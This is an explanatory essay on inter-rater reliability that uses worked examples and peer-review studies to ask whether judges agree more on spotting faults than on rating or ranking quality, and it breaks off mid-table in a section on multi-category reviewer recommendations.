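# Are human evaluators more reliable at spotting failures than at ranking quality?

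## What is being compared, and how is agreement measured?

Much quality control depends on people judging work. Journal editors send manuscripts to reviewers, radiologists read scans, teachers mark essays, and programmers check one another's code. Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge the systems' answers, then use those judgements in training. Competent people often disagree about the same work. Researchers study this disagreement as inter-rater reliability, the extent to which independent judges give the same answer about the same thing.

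Whether judges agree more about what is wrong with a piece of work than about how good it is can depend on which tasks and which statistic someone chooses to compare them. Finding faults and judging quality each cover several different tasks, and researchers measure agreement on those tasks with different statistics. People who design evaluations often assume that judges agree more about faults, because they think errors are less a matter of taste than quality is. If they are right, an organisation that wants dependable judgements should ask for faults and rely less on scores and preferences.

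### Six tasks that go under two names

Suppose a town council pays a consultant for a report on replacing its street lamps. The report has three faults, where a fault is any specific thing wrong with a piece of work. An addition error in one table overstates the yearly saving, the costs leave out maintenance, and one sentence misdescribes a survey of residents. Two judges, Ana and Ben, read the report separately.

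At first, Ana and Ben have only the text. Ana notices the bad sum and the missing maintenance costs, and Ben notices the bad sum and the misdescribed survey. This is *fault finding*, searching a piece of work for faults that nobody has pointed out. They find three faults between them but have only one in common. Ben doesn't raise the maintenance costs because he never thought about them, not because he thinks they are fine. Most disagreement in fault finding probably arises this way, with one person noticing what the other missed, so it is weak evidence of whether the two would disagree if they talked.

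The council's clerk then hands both judges a list of five alleged faults, the three real ones and two false alarms, and asks whether each is really there. Ana and Ben give the same five answers. This is *fault checking*, and with faults of this kind it would be odd if they differed: once somebody has said "add up the third column", only the adding is left. (A charge such as "the argument is hard to follow" would be another matter.)

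Evaluators can also see the same fault but disagree about its *severity*. Ana calls the wrong sum serious because the council will base its decision on that figure. Ben calls it minor because anyone can correct it in a minute.

The clerk also asks for a *threshold judgement*, a yes-or-no verdict on the whole work, which here means whether to accept the report or send it back. Ana and Ben both say to send it back, Ana mainly because of the maintenance and Ben mainly because of the survey. The clerk then asks for a *rating* out of ten, and Ana gives 4 and Ben gives 6. Last, the clerk produces a duller report by a rival firm and asks for a *ranking*, an ordering of two or more works by quality. Ana prefers the rival's report and Ben prefers the original.

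The same two people, reading the same pages, agree completely on fault checking and on the threshold judgement, share one fault in three on fault finding, and differ on severity, rating and ranking. The example is invented and proves nothing about real judges, but it shows how easily two people could disagree about the assumption while talking about different tasks, one citing fault checking in its favour and the other citing fault finding against it. Severity is especially hard to classify, since it concerns a fault but requires the same sort of weighing as a rating. The threshold judgement causes confusion too, because two judges who both say "send it back" seem to agree about what is wrong. Whether agreement on rejection is evidence of that is disputed.

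### Agreeing and being right

The consultant surveyed a random sample of 400 households in a town of 90,000 households. Ana and Ben both mark this as a fault because 400 is less than half a percent of the town. They agree, but both are wrong, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population. A sample of 400 households gives a margin of error of about five percentage points whether it is drawn from a town or a whole country. Judges can also agree because they miss the same fault. If neither Ana nor Ben had noticed the missing maintenance, their records would have matched on that point too.

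*Reliability* is how far judges give the same answer, and *accuracy* is how far their answers match the truth. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff divides reliability into stability (one judge gives the same answers on two occasions) and replicability (different judges give the same answers when they work from the same instructions). He regards accuracy as the strongest evidence, but measuring it requires a trusted standard, which is rarely available, so most researchers rely on replicability instead. The arithmetic can be the same for replicability and accuracy. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) note in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* that researchers call agreement between judges reliability and a judge's agreement with a gold standard validity.

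Disagreement between judges limits how accurate they can be on average. If two judges give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question that has a true answer, one of them must be wrong. Two judges who disagree on 30 cases out of 100 have therefore made at least 30 mistakes in 200 verdicts, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 85%. High agreement does not guarantee a minimum accuracy, because both judges can give the same wrong answer.

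Accuracy is easier to check when people look for faults than when they rate quality. Anyone can check a sum by redoing it, and an experimenter can plant faults in a text and count how many the judges find. It is much less clear what would make a rating of 6 out of 10 correct. Most evidence about accuracy therefore comes from fault-finding, while evidence about reliability comes from both tasks, so only reliability allows a direct comparison.

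### Measuring agreement on a yes-or-no question

In the simplest case, two judges answer a question that has two possible answers. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical example in which obstetricians classify 20 traces of unborn babies' heart rates as normal or abnormal. Two of the doctors, A and C, answer as follows.

| | C: abnormal | C: normal | Total |
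|---|---|---|---|
| **A: abnormal** | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| **A: normal** | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| **Total** | 9 | 11 | 20 |

*Percent agreement* is the share of cases on which the two give the same answer:

percent agreement = (both yes + both no) / all cases = (6 + 11) / 20 = 0.85

That figure lumps together agreement that something is wrong and agreement that nothing is. *Positive agreement* and *negative agreement* separate them:

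positive agreement = 2 × both yes / (2 × both yes + disagreements) = 12 / (12 + 3) = 0.80

negative agreement = 2 × both no / (2 × both no + disagreements) = 22 / (22 + 3) = 0.88

When one doctor calls a trace abnormal, the other agrees 80% of the time, averaged over both doctors' verdicts.

Some of this agreement would arise even if neither doctor looked at the traces. *Kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts it. Doctor A calls 30% of the traces abnormal and doctor C calls 45% abnormal. If they handed out verdicts at those rates without regard to the traces, both would say "abnormal" 0.30 × 0.45 = 13.5% of the time and both would say "normal" 0.70 × 0.55 = 38.5% of the time. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.52. Then:

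kappa = (percent agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than the judges' own rates would produce by chance.

The result depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of cases that fall in a category. Suppose two judges review 100 works in which faults are rare. Both flag the same work, the first judge flags seven others, the second flags eight different ones, and neither flags the remaining 84. Percent agreement is 0.85, as with the obstetricians. But two judges who say "no fault" more than nine times in ten will agree about 84% of the time by chance, so kappa drops to 0.04. Positive agreement is 0.12 and negative agreement is 0.92.

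Statisticians often call this a paradox. *Interrater agreement statistics under the two-rater dichotomous-response case with correlated decisions* (Tian, Chinchilli and colleagues, 2024) lists it among the standard complaints against kappa, along with distortions that arise when two judges say "yes" at very different rates. It also repeats Cicchetti and Feinstein's advice to report positive and negative agreement next to kappa. That advice is good, but the low kappa is not clearly a malfunction. Vanbelle and colleagues explain that kappa behaves like a measure of how well judges tell cases apart. Two people who flag eight or nine works each and have only one in common have shown little sign that they can pick out the faulty ones, so the 0.85 is more misleading than the low kappa.

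Positive agreement also depends on the base rate, because judges will agree more often on the more common verdict by chance alone. If two judges guess "yes" at the same rate, their positive agreement will, on average, roughly equal that rate. It will be about 0.8 if they say yes to 80% of cases, and about 0.2 if they say yes to 20%.

### When judges list only what they find

Ana and Ben's lists from the fault-finding task do not fit into a two-by-two table. The "both no" cell would have to hold every fault that the report might have had and did not, and nobody can count those. Carpentier, Combescure and colleagues (2017), in *Kappa statistic to measure agreement beyond chance in free-response assessments*, worked out what happens to kappa as that uncountable cell grows without limit. It settles at:

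2 × found by both / (2 × found by both + found by one judge only)

This is the formula for positive agreement again. For Ana and Ben it gives 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.50, which means that half of all the individual findings were also made by the other judge. Some researchers instead report a simpler overlap, the number of faults both judges found divided by the number of distinct faults either found. For the same two lists, that gives 1/3, or about 0.33. Both measures are valid, so a reader who sees 0.50 in one study and 0.33 in another should check the formulas before concluding that one pair of judges agreed more.

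Measured agreement also depends on the size of the unit being compared. Carpentier and colleagues applied their formula to full-body scans of 84 children, which two radiologists had read independently. A third radiologist matched up the findings: 173 lesions reported by both, 57 by only the first, and 19 by only the second. Agreement on individual lesions was 0.82. Kappa was 0.835 when the researchers divided each body into nine regions and compared only whether each region contained any lesion, and 0.919 when they compared only whether each child had any. The readings were the same each time, but larger units hide disagreements, because two radiologists who find different lesions in the same child still agree that the child has a lesion.

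The same difficulty arises when judges mark passages of text. Judges of translations, for instance, may have to highlight the exact words that are wrong. Krippendorff observes that two people's marks can agree on the label or the location without agreeing on both. Suppose Ana highlights the two words that state the false saving and Ben highlights the whole 14-word sentence containing them. They have found the same fault, but their overlap, counted word by word, is 2 × 2 / (2 + 14) = 0.25.

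### Measuring agreement on scores

Ratings need a different kind of measure, since a 6 and a 7 are closer than a 2 and a 9. The usual choice is the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the works:

intraclass correlation = variance between works / (variance between works + variance due to judges and noise)

In *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research*, Koo and Li (2016) illustrate reliability with made-up measurements of six people's spines. The true differences between people have a variance of 9.6 and the measurement errors a variance of 12.8, so reliability, the share of total variance due to true differences, is 9.6 / 22.4 = 0.43. They warn that a low value can also mean that the cases were too alike, which is called range restriction.

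Koo and Li count ten forms of the intraclass correlation, and two of the choices between them matter here. The first is whether the figure describes a single judge or the average of several. Averaging three independent judges divides the error variance by three, which would raise Koo and Li's 0.43 to 0.69 without any judge becoming more careful. The second is whether a constant difference in strictness counts as disagreement. If Ana always scores two points below Ben, the "consistency" form gives a perfect 1 and the "absolute agreement" form gives something lower. Consistency is enough for ranking works, but not for deciding which ones reach a pass mark of 5. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark (2022) report in *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability* that the verbal label for a single dataset can range from poor to almost perfect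 depending on the coefficient used, and they worry that researchers may choose whichever one makes their results look best.

*Krippendorff's alpha* is meant to cover all these cases with one formula. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) defines alpha as 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of judges and allows for missing data. For categories, any mismatch counts as a full disagreement; for scores, a mismatch counts more the further apart the two values are. In one of the paper's examples, two judges answer yes or no about ten items and agree on six, but alpha is only 0.095.

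### Why the numbers do not line up

If a study reports a kappa of 0.45 for a yes-or-no fault label and an intraclass correlation of 0.60 for an overall score, we cannot conclude that the judges were better at scoring than at labeling faults.

One reason is that agreement measures can give partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale, which aren't possible with a yes-or-no label. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, had five people read newspaper articles about an election and rate the challenger's prospects on a four-step scale, from sure loser to likely winner. The ratings gave an alpha of 0.48 when the steps were treated as unrelated categories, but 0.76 when they were treated as ordered, because most of the disagreements were only one step apart.

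Forcing an opinion into two boxes also throws information away. Suppose two judges' impressions of a set of works follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.50, and each judge then says "faulty" to the worse half. The kappa of their verdicts will be 0.33, and lower still if they both draw the line far from the middle. A kappa of 0.33 and a correlation of 0.50 can describe the same pair of minds. (The two statistics are close relatives otherwise: Vanbelle and colleagues report that kappa nearly equals the intraclass correlation of the same verdicts written as 0s and 1s, provided there are more than about 20 cases.)

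Raw percent agreement favors yes-or-no judgments about faults over quality scores, because people are more likely to agree by chance when they have fewer options. Two people who guess at random between yes and no will match half the time, while two who guess at random on a ten-point scale will match one time in ten.

Overlap measures for listed or highlighted faults are even harder to interpret, because the score expected by chance depends on the task. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a comparison of many agreement statistics, puts that chance score at about 0.5, equivalent to a kappa of 0. This figure applies when judges work through a fixed list on which about half the answers are yes. In an open search through a long document, two judges guessing at random would almost never pick the same fault, so the chance score is close to 0 and a score of 0.5 is well above chance.

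Describing agreement with adjectives does not help, because different scales give the same value different labels. Cicchetti (1993), in *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*, calls a kappa or an intraclass correlation of 0.45 "fair". A kappa of 0.45 is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's 1977 scale, and an intraclass correlation of 0.45 is "poor" by Koo and Li's guideline.

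### What a fair test would look like

To compare the two tasks fairly, the same judges would have to both spot failures and rank quality. In the obstetric example, four doctors called between 30% and 45% of the traces abnormal, and a fifth called 60% abnormal. The group's kappa is 0.75 without the fifth doctor and 0.45 with all five. One unusual judge can change kappa by more than most differences between tasks are likely to, so a study of faults with one panel and a study of quality with another are weak evidence about which task people judge more reliably.

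The judges would also have to assess the same works, since both kappa and the intraclass correlation depend on how varied the works are, and they would have to work alone. Hayes and Krippendorff ask for independent judges, common instructions and a sample of works that is at least roughly random. Krippendorff adds that letting judges discuss the instructions, or settle doubtful cases by consensus, raises agreement without making the judgements any easier for outsiders to reproduce. If judges get a ten-page manual with examples for labelling faults but only "rate from 1 to 10" for quality, the manual may explain any higher agreement on faults. A judge who has just listed three faults will also have them in mind when giving a score, so half the panel should score first.

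To compare agreement on faults with agreement on quality, a researcher can divide the quality scores into pass and fail, with the cutoff set so that the fail rate matches the base rate of the fault label, and compute kappa for both. Rankings fit this method fairly well, because "which of these two is better?" also has two possible answers. Alternatively, the researcher can count the faults each judge found in each work and compute the same single-judge form of intraclass correlation for the counts and the scores. However, two judges' counts can match even when they found different faults. Ana and Ben each found two faults in the street-lamp report, but only one of the faults was the same.

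The sample also has to be large enough to distinguish a real difference in agreement from sampling error. For the five obstetricians and their 20 traces, Vanbelle and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval of 0.22 to 0.67 around the kappa of 0.45.

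## Why might faults be easier to agree on than merit?

There are good reasons to expect judges to agree more about faults than about merit, but most of them apply to faults that somebody has already noticed. The reasons to doubt this mostly concern how hard faults are to notice.

### Rules and weights

A total is either right or wrong. When Ana says that the total in the street-lamp report is wrong, she applies a rule that Ben also accepts, and neither of them has to decide how much arithmetic matters. But a judge who calls the report good has to decide which qualities count, how much of each the report has, and how far strength in one makes up for weakness in another.

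Differences in weighting are enough to reverse a ranking. Suppose Ana and Ben compare the original report with its rival. The original has three faults but proposes a scheme that the council could start next month. The rival has one trivial fault, a mislabelled map, but proposes very little. Ana and Ben agree on each report's marks out of ten for accuracy and usefulness. But Ana thinks accuracy should count for 70% of the total and Ben thinks 30%, so Ana could rank the rival first while Ben ranks the original first.

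| | Original | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (both judges) | 4 | 8 |
| Usefulness (both judges) | 9 | 5 |
| **Ana's total** (70% accuracy, 30% usefulness) | 5.5 | 7.1 |
| **Ben's total** (30% accuracy, 70% usefulness) | 7.5 | 5.9 |

Ana prefers the rival and Ben prefers the original, although they agree on every fault and strength. With these marks, anyone who gives accuracy more than half the weight will agree with Ana. Judges with different priorities can still agree when one report is better on both counts, because the weights then make no difference.

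Real judges may also disagree about the marks themselves. Lee (2012), in *A Kuhnian Critique of Psychometric Research on Peer Review*, draws on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's point that two scientists can both value accuracy and still disagree about which theory is more accurate, because the definition of a value doesn't settle how to apply it. Similarly, two reviewers can both value novelty and disagree about whether a paper is novel.

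If shared rules make faults easier to agree on, reviewers should agree more about a paper's methods, which textbooks cover, than about its importance. The single-reviewer reliabilities that Lee collects don't show this consistently. At *Educational Psychology* the figure was 0.23 for research design and 0.12 for significance. At the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* it was 0.19 for design and analysis and 0.28 for importance. For proposals to the Australian Research Council it was 0.15 for methodology and 0.17 for originality.

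These figures are only weak evidence against the claim, because a score for methods is still a rating. The reviewer has to weigh, for example, a small sample against a clever control group, and may let a general impression of the paper influence the score. A commentary on Cicchetti's survey of peer review reports that Marsh and Ball (1989) had reviewers rate manuscripts on 21 separate items and found a substantial "halo effect" of this kind.

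### Why a known fault carries so much force

Once a judge has named a fault, other people can check it, as Ben could with the bad sum. This is probably the best argument that faults are easier to agree on than merit, but it applies to any specific statement. "The survey used a random sample" names a strength, and Ben can check that just as easily. If people agree more on named faults than on overall quality, the reason may be that the named faults are more specific.

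A serious fault can also be enough to decide the verdict. Engineers who disagree about a bridge design's elegance and cost will still reject it if a beam cannot hold the load. No single virtue is enough to get a design approved. But this argument assumes that everyone notices the fault. Suppose two engineers will each approve the design unless they spot the weak beam. If each independently has a 90% chance of spotting it, they will give the same verdict 82% of the time. If each has a 50% chance, they will give the same verdict only half the time, as often as if they had chosen at random.

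Psychologists have long held that people give more weight to bad than to good. Alves (2016), in *Manifestations and Consequences of Negative Information's Great Diversity*, cites research in which a person with one good trait and one bad trait made a bad impression overall. If all judges give faults extra weight, their verdicts should be closer when they have all seen the same fault. However, *Rethinking the Negativity Bias* argues that psychologists have stated the general principle so loosely that the results they offer in support could equally count against it.

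*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) offers some evidence from 369 professional evaluators, who scored 97 research proposals in two competitions run by an American medical school. The researchers then showed most of them invented scores from "other reviewers" and let them revise their own. On scales of eight or nine points, evaluators lowered their scores by an average of 0.73 after seeing lower scores and raised them by 0.46 after seeing higher ones. In the second competition they also explained their decisions, and those who had seen lower scores tended to look for weaknesses.

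The gap is smaller among evaluators who started near the middle of the scale, the only ones who could have seen either higher or lower scores. For them, the simplest estimates were 0.63 down and 0.56 up, though controlling for the exact starting score widened this to 0.66 and 0.50. The experiment also measured influence. Evaluators who move towards a low score they have just seen will agree more, but they are no longer judging independently.

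When judges work alone, giving extra weight to faults can either increase or reduce their agreement. It brings Ana's and Ben's verdicts closer if both notice the missing maintenance costs, but drives them further apart if only Ana does.

### Faults have to be found first

Suppose a long report contains many faults, and each judge has a 30% chance of noticing any one of them. Both judges will notice 9% of the faults, exactly one will notice 42%, and both will miss the remaining 49%. The overlap formula for listed faults then gives:

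agreement = 2 × 9 / (2 × 9 + 42) = 0.30

The agreement score equals the chance of noticing a fault whenever the faults are equally hard to spot and the judges search independently. If Ana and Ben each have a 30% chance of noticing any fault, they could have identical standards, accept every item on each other's lists, and still score 0.30. Agreement rises if some faults are easier to spot than others. If half the faults each have a 50% chance of being noticed and the other half a 10% chance, each judge still finds 30% on average, but agreement rises to 0.43.

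Reviewers have limited attention and find only some of the errors in a paper. They also focus on different things. Lee cites Fiske and Fogg's 1990 analysis of more than 400 reviews of 153 psychology manuscripts, in which two reviewers of the same paper rarely raised the same critical point, even to disagree about it.

There may also be more ways to be bad than to be good. Alves, Koch and Unkelbach (2017), in *Why good is more alike than bad*, attribute this to good qualities usually being moderate. A report can be too long or too short, too technical or too vague, too timid or too rash. If each of these three attributes can be too low, right or too high, there are 27 combinations, and only one is right on all three.

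*A General Valence Asymmetry in Similarity* (Koch, Alves and colleagues, 2016) tested whether good things are more alike than bad things. People arranged words on a screen so that similar words sat close together, and they placed the good words closer together than the bad ones. The same pattern appeared with good and bad experiences from people's own lives, and in similarities calculated from existing ratings of about 14,000 words and 1,000 pictures. Alves adds that the good words in one set appeared together more often on web pages and in a collection of 738 books, though he grants that this could reflect how writers see the world.

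None of these experiments tested whether two judges find the same fault in the same piece of work. A wider variety of possible faults presumably gives Ana and Ben more chances to complain about different things. But variety might help with fault checking, because a distinctive fault may be easy to confirm even if it is hard to predict. Alves also found that people were better at recognising bad words they had seen before than good ones, which he attributes to the bad words being less alike.

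Leising, Ostrovski and Zimmermann (2013), in *Are We Talking About the Same Person Here?*, measured agreement about personalities by having 209 people describe 15 public figures using 30 adjectives. Two people who both liked a figure gave much more similar descriptions, while shared dislike went with lower agreement. This is roughly the opposite of what we would expect if faults were easier to agree on than merit. However, much of the extra agreement among admirers arose because they described the figure in generally positive terms, so it may reflect shared enthusiasm more than shared insight. Disliking a public figure is also different from finding a specific fault in a piece of work, such as a gap in a budget.

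### Why an editor might want disagreement

Reviewers are often supposed to assess different things, so low overlap between their reports isn't necessarily a failure. In another commentary on Cicchetti, the former journal editor John Bailar imagines an editor sending a paper on a blood-pressure drug trial to a cardiologist, a pharmacologist and a statistician. Each should notice different problems. If their reports match too closely, Bailar thinks, the editor has chosen badly and some of the reviewers are redundant.

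Some arithmetic supports Bailar. Suppose three reviewers each find 30% of a paper's faults. If they all find the same ones, their agreement is perfect and the editor learns of 30%. If they search independently, the editor learns of about 66%. If their lists don't overlap at all, their measured agreement is zero and the editor learns of 90%.

This works only if the editor uses the comments. Bailar did, and sometimes published a paper that three reviewers had advised against, because he treated reviewers as sources of information rather than as voters. Hill, in *Disagreements in peer review*, objects to turning reviews into numbers early and averaging them, since averaging loses the reasons. He would rather reviewers discussed their differences.

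Useful disagreement of this kind comes from people noticing different true things. That doesn't justify two statisticians disagreeing about whether the same test was appropriate, or a grant decision depending on which two experts happened to be free. Lee argues that some disagreement is reasonable, but she says that nobody yet knows how much, and she does not claim that peer review works as it should.

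### Comparing two works instead of scoring one

Judges who rate a report rely on a standard that nobody has written down, so if Ana gives it a 4 and Ben gives it a 6, she may only be a harsher marker. Asking them which of two reports is better removes the effect of harshness, because a harsh judge marks both reports down equally. Harshness still affects fault finding, because a judge has to decide whether a weakness is bad enough to mention, and a harsh judge will mention more weaknesses.

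The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out how to turn such comparisons into measurements. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, starts from the observation that the same person, comparing the same two things twice, may answer differently. Impressions of a work vary around a typical value, so the better of two works wins most comparisons but not all, and the share it wins shows how far apart the two are. In his simplest version:

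distance between two works = 1.41 × z

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve that corresponds to the winning share, and the unit of distance is the standard deviation of people's impressions of a single work. If 75% of judges prefer one report, z is 0.67 and the reports are 0.95 units apart. Two judges will give the same answer 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). If 95% prefer it, the distance is 2.33 units and two judges will agree 90.5% of the time. So how well people agree on rankings depends heavily on which works they compare.

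Thurstone thought the method could safely be applied to a group of judges unless they were divided by "prejudices for or against particular elements" of the work. Ana and Ben, with their 70% and 30%, are divided in this way. Comparison corrects for a marker's harshness, but not for differences in priorities like theirs.

Examiners who assess essays by comparing them often cite the psychologist Donald Laming, who wrote that "there is no absolute judgment" and that people only ever compare one thing with another. *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs, 2022) points out that these examiners tend to leave out what Laming said next, that these comparisons are "little better than ordinal". Laming thought people were better at comparing than at scoring, but not good at either. He used his research to argue that examinations should stick to questions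 with objectively right answers, which is closer to an argument for checking faults than for ranking essays.

Kelly and colleagues also doubt that findings about handwriting samples and short statements apply to long documents. A judge can take in two lines of handwriting at a glance, but has to remember the first of two 40-page reports while reading the second, and may fall back on the private standard that the comparison was meant to replace.

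### What each side should expect to find

The shared-rules and attention explanations both predict good agreement on a named fault that anyone can check, so high agreement there doesn't help decide between them. Their predictions differ when judges search for faults on their own. If shared rules matter more, two judges' lists should overlap well wherever the faults clearly break a rule. If attention matters more, the lists should overlap poorly for long or difficult works even when the faults are plain errors, and most of the disagreement should disappear once the judges swap lists.

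The argument from fatal faults implies that judges will agree on rejecting bad work and give the same reason. If work can be bad in many ways, they may agree on rejecting it just as often but give different reasons. A study that records only the verdicts can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

If people react to faults strongly and in similar ways, they should also agree about how serious a known fault is. They should disagree about severity roughly as much as they disagree about ratings if severity depends instead on their own standards and priorities.

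Judges should agree more on rankings when the works differ widely in quality or when one is better in every respect, and less when the works are close or have opposite strengths. On an easy set of comparisons, ranking could well produce more agreement than an open search for faults. If faults are easier to judge in general, the search should produce more agreement even when the same judges do both tasks on those easy comparisons.

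## Does greater agreement on rejection show that faults are easier to judge?

Journal reviewers seem to agree more often when they reject a paper than when they accept one, but most of this difference is a product of arithmetic. The pattern looks like evidence that people find faults easier to judge than merit, because a reviewer who rejects a paper has presumably found something wrong with it. Cicchetti reported the pattern in a survey of peer review first published in 1991, and Lee still treated it as an established finding in 2012.

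### The gap between acceptance and rejection

Reviewers usually choose among several recommendations, so Cicchetti first had to reduce them to two. For the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology*, he counted "accept" and "accept subject to revision" as acceptance, and "resubmit" and "reject" as rejection. This split was consistent with the editor's decisions. The journal published 86% of the manuscripts that both reviewers accepted under this split and turned down 95% of those that both rejected.

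He then measured how often a second reviewer agreed when the first recommended acceptance (positive agreement) and when the first recommended rejection (negative agreement). Across three psychology journals and one medical journal, agreement on acceptance ranged from 44% to 66% and agreement on rejection from 70% to 78%.

The result was similar for grant proposals. Two separate groups of reviewers, one recruited by the US National Science Foundation and the other by a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, had scored the same 150 proposals. Cicchetti compared the two groups' average scores, counting 40 or more out of 50 as high. The groups agreed on 54% of high ratings and 76% of low ones. Agreement was also lower on high ratings than on low ones in chemical dynamics (41% against 70%), solid-state physics (60% against 73%) and economics (60% against 83%), but the difference was statistically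 significant only for the three fields combined.

Cicchetti noted possible exceptions. Nearly all the journals that researchers had studied were general ones with high rejection rates, where reviewers may read mainly to find faults. More specialised journals such as *Physical Review*, which accepted between 73% and 81% of submissions, might show more agreement on acceptance than on rejection. And in one set of grant applications to the American Heart Association, reviewers seemed to agree most about the proposals with the best grades and least about those with the worst. The grant result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a proposal can only get an average close to the top of the scale if nearly every reviewer scores it highly.

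### What guessing would produce

In a commentary on Cicchetti's survey, the psychologist Gerald Wasserman worried that the finding of greater agreement on rejection would make funders complacent, because if reviewers reliably kept out bad research, their disagreement about which good research to support would matter less. He rebuilt the grant figures as a table, treating each of the two groups of reviewers as one person and assuming that both gave high ratings equally often.

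| | Second reviewer: high | Second reviewer: low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer: high** | 28 | 24 | 52 |
| **First reviewer: low** | 24 | 74 | 98 |
| **Total** | 52 | 98 | 150 |

The two rates come straight from the rows: 28 / 52 = 54% and 74 / 98 = 76%.

Wasserman then imagined reviewers who decide each case at random, each drawing a ball from their own bucket of 52 white balls (accept) and 98 black ones (reject). When the first reviewer draws white, the second also draws white 52 times in 150, or 35% of the time. When the first draws black, the second also draws black 65% of the time. These random reviewers agree more on rejection than on acceptance by 30 percentage points, while the gap for the real reviewers was only 22 points.

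Reading the proposals raised agreement on high ratings by 19 points, from 35% to 54%, and agreement on low ratings by 11 points, from 65% to 76%. Each gain was about 30% of the possible increase, so the larger gain for high ratings does not show that reviewers are better at recognising good work either.

Wasserman thought it clearer to count proposals. By chance, two reviewers would both rate about 18 proposals high and 64 low, and would split on 68. The actual reviewers both rated 28 high and 74 low, and split on 48. Their agreement therefore exceeded chance by about ten proposals for both high and low ratings.

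### Why the two verdicts share one kappa

The match between the two tens is not a coincidence. Suppose each reviewer accepts a share p of all works and rejects a share q, where q = 1 − p, and suppose they split on a share d. Because they accept equally often, half of the splits go each way, and both reviewers accept p − d/2 of the works. Then:

agreement on acceptance = (p − d/2) / p = 1 − d/(2p)

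agreement on rejection = (q − d/2) / q = 1 − d/(2q)

If acceptance is rarer than rejection, p is smaller than q, and agreement on acceptance has to be lower. Guessing would give agreement of p on acceptance and q on rejection, so correcting for chance gives:

kappa for acceptance = (1 − d/(2p) − p) / (1 − p) = 1 − d/(2pq)

kappa for rejection = (1 − d/(2q) − q) / (1 − q) = 1 − d/(2pq)

When evaluators have only two options, chance-corrected agreement is the same for acceptance and rejection, because every disagreement consists of one acceptance and one rejection and so counts once against each. For the grant proposals, the observed disagreement (d) is 0.32 and the disagreement expected by chance (2pq) is 0.453, so kappa is 0.29 for both high and low ratings.

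The result also holds when one reviewer is more generous than the other, provided the figures for chance agreement take that difference into account. (Cicchetti's own kappa for the 150 proposals is 0.32, probably because the two groups weren't equally generous. In economics, one group gave 18 high averages and the other gave 12.) Marilyn Demorest, in another commentary on Cicchetti, reached the same conclusion from the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology* figures.

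Rearranging the algebra gives a useful rule:

agreement on a verdict = its base rate + kappa × (1 − its base rate)

Here are the survey's main results again, with the agreement that guessing at the same rates would produce.

| | Acceptance: actual (guessing) | Rejection: actual (guessing) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of Abnormal Psychology* | 44% (35%) | 70% (65%) | 0.14 |
| Medical specialty journal | 50% (33%) | 76% (67%) | 0.26 |
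| *Developmental Review* | 52% (35%) | 74% (65%) | 0.27 |
| *American Psychologist* | 66% (39%) | 78% (61%) | 0.45 |
| Grant proposals | 54% (35%) | 76% (65%) | 0.29 |

The commentator Eckberg asked Cicchetti why he concluded that reviewers agree more on rejection when they might simply reject more often. Cicchetti replied that these were separate matters. At the *Journal of Abnormal Psychology*, reviewers agreed on 203 of 462 acceptances (44%) and 600 of 857 rejections (70%). A significance test found that a gap this large would arise less than once in 100,000 times if the two agreement rates were really equal. But equal rates are the wrong comparison, because reviewers who decided at random, accepting and rejecting at the same overall rates, would have agreed on about 35% of acceptances and 65% of rejections. That gap would also have passed the test easily.

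If base rates explain the gap, it should reverse at journals where reviewers accept most papers. Cicchetti reported one such reversal in *Peer review* (1996), his response to later critics. Reviewers for a major chemistry journal with an acceptance rate above 70% agreed significantly more on acceptance than on rejection. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of the German journal *Deutsches Ärzteblatt International*, found 84% agreement on acceptance, with or without revision, and 31% on rejection. If the researchers calculated those rates in Cicchetti's way, the reviewers must have recommended rejection about 19% of the time, and guessing would have produced 81% agreement on acceptance and 19% on rejection. The implied kappa is 0.15, close to the study's 0.16. The title's "substantial" refers to a different statistic, Gwet's, which was 0.63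 because it assumes much less chance agreement when one verdict dominates.

In *The worthy on the unworthy* (Times Higher Education, 1995), Peter Bowbrick reviews a book about the German chemistry journal *Angewandte Chemie*. He reports higher agreement on rejection, even though the journal accepted 72% of the 449 short papers in the sample. He gives no figures for that agreement, and complains that the book's author sometimes counted "accept with major rewriting" as a flat rejection.

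The choice of how to group verdicts can decide which one shows higher agreement. *Editorial Peer Reviewers' Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* analysed 5,881 reviews of 2,264 manuscripts at the *Journal of General Internal Medicine*. About 28% of the reviews recommended rejection, 28% acceptance and 45% revision. Kappa for "reject" against everything else was only 0.11, which by the rule above means roughly 36% agreement on rejection and 75% on not rejecting. If revision had been grouped with rejection, rejection would have been the more common verdict, and the same reviews would almost certainly have shown higher agreement on it than on acceptance.

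### When reviewers have more than two options

Cicchetti accepted the proof for two categories, writing that Demorest and Wasserman "are both right." But many journals offer five or six options, which the proof doesn't cover. Reviewers who don't choose "reject" can then choose among several other labels, so kappa can be higher for one label than for another.

Cicchetti offered figures for the medical journal in the table above, whose reviewers assessed 866 manuscripts using six labels. He gave partial credit when reviewers chose different labels: 0.8 for labels one step apart, 0.6 for two, and so on down to 0 for "accept/excellent" against "reject".

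| Label | Share of recommendations | Agreement | By chance | Kappa |
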